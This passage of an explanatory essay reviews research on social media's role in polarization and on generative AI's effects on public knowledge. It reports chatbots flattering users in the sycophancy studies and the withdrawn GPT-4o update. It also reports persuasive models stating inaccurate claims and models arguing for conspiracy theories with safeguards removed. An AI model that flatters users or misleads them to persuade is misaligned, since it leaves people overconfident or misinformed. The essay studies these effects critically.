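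Budak and colleagues argue that public debate exaggerates exposure to false and extreme content by citing large numbers without the totals needed to put them in context. Russian trolls, for example, reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but their posts made up 0.004 percent of what Americans saw in the news feed. Around that election, untrustworthy sites received 5.9 percent of Americans' visits to news sites. When television is included, fake news sites make up about 0.1 percent of the media Americans consume.

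Exposure to dubious and extremist content is also very uneven. One percent of Twitter users accounted for 80 percent of the exposure to links from dubious sites around the 2016 election. In late 2020, 6.3 percent of YouTube users accounted for about 80 percent of the exposure to extremist channels, and many of them had subscribed to the channels or followed links from fringe sites. Only 0.4 percent of YouTube's recommendations pointed to such channels. When Parler, a far-right social network, went offline in 2021, its users found similar material elsewhere.

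These figures are good evidence against the idea that the typical voter mostly sees fake news, but they count less against the Consilience Project, which worries as much about slanted but accurate material. Lists of unreliable websites miss that material, as well as politicians' false claims that respectable outlets repeat. Hostile posts are also less rare than fake news, making up about a tenth of the posts in the feeds Piccardi and colleagues studied, although the study excluded people who saw little politics. Budak and colleagues want platforms held accountable for what they show the heaviest consumers of extreme material. They also expect the problem to be worse outside the United States and Western Europe, where platforms spend less on moderation and researchers have much less data.

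Williams gives a competing history of the American breakdown that begins long before Facebook. After the Democrats embraced civil rights and the Republicans courted white voters who opposed integration, the parties gradually sorted themselves by race, religion and region. In 1987 the Reagan administration ended the fairness doctrine, which had required broadcasters to treat controversial topics evenhandedly, and Rush Limbaugh's radio show went national the next year. Educated professionals moved toward the Democrats, and many Republicans came to see universities, newspapers and health agencies as belonging to the other side. Republican leaders, above all Trump, then told this distrustful audience false stories, such as the claim that the 2020 election was stolen. Fox News still reaches more Republicans than any other news source, and 57 percent of Republicans say they watch it regularly.

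Two comparisons support this history. Between 1996 and 2016, polarization grew most among older Americans, who used social media least. In a study of twelve wealthy countries over four decades, dislike between parties fell in half of them, even though social media spread in all of them. So social media alone can't be enough to polarize a country. It could still worsen polarization in a country whose parties have already sorted themselves, and it could indirectly affect older Americans who never open X, since they may watch television hosts who use it.

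Williams also asks why a technology that supposedly harms everyone's judgment would do so much more damage on the right, when platforms don't run separate algorithms for liberals and conservatives. The experiment on X suggests a partial answer. The same algorithm favored conservative posts in the feeds of Democrats and everyone else, and it seems to have persuaded mainly people who already leaned conservative. But the experiment took place in 2023, when the trends Williams describes were already decades old.

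### What a trial on individuals can miss

Defenders of the project's view have a serious reply to the null results. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers can't work out social media's effect on a society by adding up short-term effects on separate users. It compares trials that measure those short-term effects to testing a power grid by raising the load on a few substations. The rest of the grid compensates, and the testers wrongly conclude that heavy demand doesn't cause blackouts.

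An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen on social media. Suppose people would see 10 hostile posts a day if no platform had ever ranked by engagement. Ranking adds 2 by moving hostile posts up. Over the years, politicians also learn from it that insults get attention, and they write enough of them to add 5 a day to everyone's feed, ranked or not. A trial that gives some users a chronological feed will compare 17 posts with 15 and measure an effect of 2, although the full effect of ranking is 7.

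Some evidence supports the part about politicians. Frimer and colleagues measured a 23 percent increase in incivility among American politicians on Twitter and attributed it partly to the approval that uncivil tweets received. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also cite natural experiments based on the uneven spread of internet access or social media across places. These studies fairly consistently link social media to more hate crime, lower trust and more support for populists. They have their own weakness, because places that get fast internet early may differ in other ways.

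A short break from a feed also may not undo the effects of long use. Longtime users of a language app who stop for a week will still speak the language, but that doesn't mean the app taught them nothing. The lopsided result on X is what we would expect if feeds have lasting effects.

The reply does not rescue the essays by itself, though. If trials on individuals can't reveal a society-wide effect, a null result doesn't show that the effect is large, and a positive result such as Piccardi's doesn't show that society would change by the same amount. The reply would also be worthless if it could excuse any result at all, so it matters that researchers could test it:

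- A platform could change the ranking for whole clusters of friends and relatives at once, and leave other clusters alone. If spillovers matter, effects should be larger than when scattered individuals switch. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no trial that has done this.
- When a platform changes what it rewards, researchers could track politicians and news outlets for several years. Those who depend heavily on the platform should change their tone more than those who barely use it.
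- Modelers could use small experiments to predict what a change will do across a whole network and then check the prediction.

Community Notes is X's system for attaching crowd-written corrections to posts. Experiments suggested that the notes substantially reduce sharing, but a model of how posts spread predicted that they would barely reduce exposure, because influential accounts reach most of their audience before a note appears. Later observations confirmed that the notes were too slow to reduce engagement with misinformation by much.

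### Other ways to rank a feed

Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on what users say they want instead of what they click on, reordering each participant's tweets by which ones the person said they wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility toward the reader's opponents stayed about the same. A version that broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets reduced that hostility without adding more tweets from the reader's own side. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so it doesn't test what a platform could do with its full supply.

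Another approach, often called bridging, favors posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions in a field experiment with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. The experiment lasted six months, from before the 2024 American election until after the inauguration. A browser extension gave each participant either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives. Averaged over all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

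The version closest to selecting posts by approval across political divides replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. It reduced the time people spent on X, but its estimated reduction in polarization was not statistically significant. Two other versions produced statistically significant reductions in polarization. One promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning and demoted insults and outrage, for a reduction of 0.042 standard deviations. The other added stories from 95 credible news outlets of varied politics, up to 15 percent of the feed, for a reduction of 0.044 standard deviations.

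These effects are very small, and with ten main outcomes, one of them could easily reach statistical significance by chance. But all five versions moved polarization in the same direction, and the extension worked only on computers, which may have limited its effect because people mostly use social media on phones. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed the ranking for everyone, because politicians and influencers would then have a reason to write differently. The case against engagement ranking depends on the same assumption, which is plausible but untested.

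The commercial cost looks modest. Averaged over the five versions, people spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. However, users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms on average, and the decline was largest among people whose feeds contained the added news.

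## What does generative AI add to the problem?

The Consilience Project's *It's a MAD Information War* appeared in 2021, the year before ChatGPT, but anticipated several political uses of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. It described "cyborg armies" in which one person runs dozens or hundreds of fake accounts, many of them automated. It also warned of deepfakes, which are forged recordings of people doing or saying things they never did, and described a hypothetical voter in a virtual-reality headset receiving a political message from the simulated image of a dead father.

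Generative AI is already being used to create fake social media accounts. *A Russian Bot Farm Used AI to Lie to Americans. What Now?*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a Russian operation that used AI to invent people of several nationalities, many of them supposedly American, with photos and short biographies. The accounts posted mostly on X.

The project did not foresee that people would put their questions directly to AI. Its essays describe AI that works in the background, choosing posts and running bots. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, and some ask about politics, health and their marriages. A chatbot writes its answer for one person in private, so nobody else can dispute it in the comments.

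AI could damage the epistemic commons by making persuasion and fake participation easy, by flattering users until they are too sure of their views, or by drawing readers away from the sources it relies on. The evidence for each is quite different.

### Cheap persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on the subject, in which 76,977 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. In one of the experiments, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o raised agreement by 8.6 and 11.8 points relative to a control group. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written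 by the same model, and more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

Giving the models personal information about each person added only 0.4 points to their persuasive effect on average, although the project expected persuasion to work by exploiting such information. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence worked much better, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

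Many of the facts were wrong. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in an average conversation. The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people, since telling one model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. The inaccuracy may arise because a model that has to produce many claims quickly runs out of good ones.

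A campaign would not need the best model. Additional training raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching that of the older GPT-4o.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to prepare and offered cash prizes. AI was still more persuasive, by 4.6 points. It replied almost instantly and wrote 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants could also barely detect inaccuracy, as the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied.

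In a follow-up five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

The bigger limitation is that most people don't spend 15 minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot unless somebody pays them. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8 percent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Suppose, unrealistically, that all of them had talked to one that promoted the same position. If the effect matched the one measured months later, average opinion among all adults would move by 0.08 × 1.9, or about 0.15 points out of 100, which is negligible. If they all had the conversation on election day, it would move by 0.08 × 12.9, or about 1 point. That might matter in a very close race, although people can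 change their minds about a policy without changing their vote.

### Fakes at election time

Elections so far support the skeptics. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that the outsized effects many people had predicted for 2024 did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. American campaigns then spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms (Deck, 2026). This was over 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle, which implies that the earlier figure was only about $60,000. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90 percent of the ads, and the Republicans lost badly. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) notes that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won a Senate seat in Texas.

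These results are stronger evidence against a decisive effect than against a small one. Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the ads, and many things besides advertising affect a midterm election.

Fabricated participation could do harm even if it changes no votes. Citizens and officials judge public opinion partly by how many people seem to hold a view, and journalists treat separate reports as confirmation of each other. One program running a thousand accounts can mislead them all by appearing to be a thousand independent people. Fake contributors can also fool editors. According to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The number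 of stories is weak evidence of how many people read or believed them.

Experts quoted in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) suggested that the real harm may be deeper divisions and lost trust. One such worry is that politicians will dismiss genuine evidence as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024) with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation regained some support when it had been reported in text, but mostly not when there was video. The experiments took place before convincing fake video was cheap to make, so video may now offer less protection against such false claims.

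### Assistants tuned to please

Zak Stein, one of the project's leads, thinks emotional attachment to AI is a greater danger than persuasion by strangers. In a 2026 interview summarized in Center for Humane Technology's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We're Not Ready*, Stein argues that the attention economy is giving way to an "attachment economy." Companies that sell AI companions compete for people's emotional bonds, much as social media companies competed for their time. Stein thinks these bonds shape a person's identity and ability to trust.

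Stein's argument connects to the epistemic commons through what psychologists call reality testing. People check their beliefs partly by watching how others react, and a friend may frown at a bad idea. A chatbot, Stein says, has no inner state to read and never tires of its user. Stein hypothesizes that spending long hours trying to read a mind that isn't there disrupts the brain's "mirror neuron" activity and can bring on psychosis-like states in people with no history of them. Stein worries even more about milder cases, in which people come to prefer confiding in machines.

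The evidence consists mainly of conversation transcripts, interviews with users and families, and stories that Stein's research coalition is collecting. It can show that severe harm happens and suggest how it develops, but not how common it is, or how often a chatbot caused a crisis rather than being used by someone already in one. The neuroscience is also shakier than the interview suggests. In *The Myth of Mirror Neurons* (2014), the neuroscientist Gregory Hickok disputed that these cells explain how people understand each other. The Center for Humane Technology describes therapy and companionship as the most common use of AI, but when OpenAI researchers classified ChatGPT messages in 2025, only 1.9 percent concerned relationships or personal reflection. That is still a great many conversations, and the figure excludes apps designed for companionship.

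There is better evidence for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It arises because developers adjust their models partly according to which answers people rate highly, and people like to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and said it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users. Training on such feedback resembles engagement optimization, but uses ratings instead of clicks.

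*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again, so a company that follows its customers' preferences will tend to make the problem worse.

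In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues found an effect in politics similar to the one in personal quarrels. In experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with agreeable chatbots made political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Participants considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased. These chatbots seem to produce in individual users what the project calls epistemic hubris.

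Both studies measured people shortly after brief conversations. People have also always been able to choose flattering friends and newspapers. Developers can reduce sycophancy when they decide to, as OpenAI did. So far, each company decides for itself whether to accept slightly less satisfied customers in exchange for better-informed ones.

### Answers without visits

A chatbot that summarizes the news depends on somebody else to report it. Publishers earn advertising and subscription money from visits to their sites, and Wikipedia finds its editors and donors among its readers. If people read only the summary, which the industry calls a "zero-click" search, the source gets nothing for its work, and publishers have less money to fund new articles.

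The Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits, compared with 15 percent when there was no summary. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1 percent of those visits. Part of the difference could reflect the kinds of question that trigger summaries, but broader traffic data also show a decline. Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers, found that Google sent news sites about a third fewer visits in November 2025 than a year earlier. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human visits to Wikipedia had fallen by roughly 8 percent in a year, and blamed both AI and social video.

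The clearest causal evidence concerns Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), compared it with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 percent relative to these sites. The decline extended beyond trivial questions. A programmer who asks a chatbot may get a faster answer, but that answer isn't posted online for the next person with the same problem.

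News organizations were in trouble long before chatbots, as the closures of local papers since 2004 show. Some now sell AI companies the right to use their work, which could replace the lost revenue, but a small-town paper has much less bargaining power than the *New York Times*.

In an interview in *AI and Epistemic Risk* (Hendrix, 2024), the Northeastern University media scholar John Wihbey describes a deeper danger. AI models learn from the human past, but much of what matters in a democracy is new and unpredictable, such as a grievance nobody has yet put into words. He also worries about feedback loops. For example, an entrepreneur might set up an automated news service in a town without a paper. The service selects a school-board story to feature, and residents turn up angry at the next meeting. It then reports their anger as news, and the town ends up debating an agenda that no person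 chose.

Wihbey's argument is more a philosophical warning than a measurement of an effect, and he also expects AI to help reporters, for instance by finding old coverage. Chatbots that search the web are no longer limited to the past in the way he described, but they still rely on someone to attend the meeting and write about it.

Estimates of how often AI gives wrong answers about the news vary widely with the question. Bode and Groome report that chatbots were right about 92 to 95 percent of the time on when, where and how to vote, and less often in Spanish. Even a 5 percent error rate is rather high for the location of a polling place. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test of four leading chatbots by the company Forum AI, in which nearly 36 percent of answers about elections contained at least one factual error.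 A study for the *New York Times* in early 2026, cited in States United's *AI and Elections*, found that Google's AI summaries cited sources that did not support them at rates of 37 to 56 percent, depending on the model. An unsupported answer can still be true, but readers can't confirm it from the cited source.

Newer chatbots are not always more reliable. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35 percent of its tests in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year before (The Next Web, *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*, 2026). Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero, so their willingness to answer seems to have grown faster than their reliability.

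### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

The same technology can also improve people's beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading. A follow-up by Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the method also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so it doesn't depend on special trust in AI.

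These results undermine the idea that evidence can't change partisans' minds. Few people have a friend who will patiently answer detailed questions at any hour, such as the temperature at which steel melts, but a chatbot can do this for millions of people. The project itself wrote in 2021 that the technology behind information warfare could instead support the most powerful educational system humans have ever had.

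Ordinary chatbots also resist political falsehoods better than the NewsGuard figure suggests. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), no model affirmed misleading election claims more than 4 percent of the time, though two gave vague or hedged answers in about a fifth of cases. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test run with NewsGuard, found that chatbots mostly rejected false stories spread by foreign governments. Google-style AI summaries did worse, but still rejected most of them. But Ahmed reports that most chatbots could not identify AI-generated pictures, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

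*AI could reverse social media's worst consequence*, an article reposted by Mewayz, makes the more ambitious argument that chatbots could partly undo the fragmentation social media brought. It contends that different models converge on a common, largely accurate picture of reality, and that AI companies, unlike social media companies, have an economic incentive to be accurate. A law firm, for example, will not keep paying for a system that invents cases. If the article is right, chatbots might draw millions of users toward expert opinion, much as broadcasters once did.

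Condorcet's theorem suggests that relying on the same AI model could make a majority of voters less accurate. Suppose every voter copied one model that was right 90 percent of the time. The majority would also be right 90 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for 10,001 independent voters who are each right only 51 percent of the time. Real voters are far from independent, so a good model might still be an improvement. But everyone would share its mistakes, and fewer people would be in a position to notice them.

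### What the system is for, and who decides

Chatbots can make people's beliefs more or less accurate, depending on what their makers and users tell them to do. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which was told to argue either for or against the theory. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version did about the same. Participants liked the model better when it argued for the conspiracy. Encouragingly, telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead people, but this safeguard works only if someone gives the instruction.

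AI companies also have a weaker commercial incentive to be accurate for people chatting at home than for law firms. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. A company that earns money from advertising in its assistant has a reason to keep users talking, and the studies of sycophancy suggest that having the assistant agree with users would help.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note that persuasive AI could give power to whoever builds it, even if everyone had equal access, because the builders decide which positions it will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, though. An incident in May 2025 showed how easily a chatbot can be made to push a position. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorized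 change to its instructions. Users noticed because the replies were clumsy and posted publicly on X. A subtler change to a chatbot that people consult in private would be much harder to spot.
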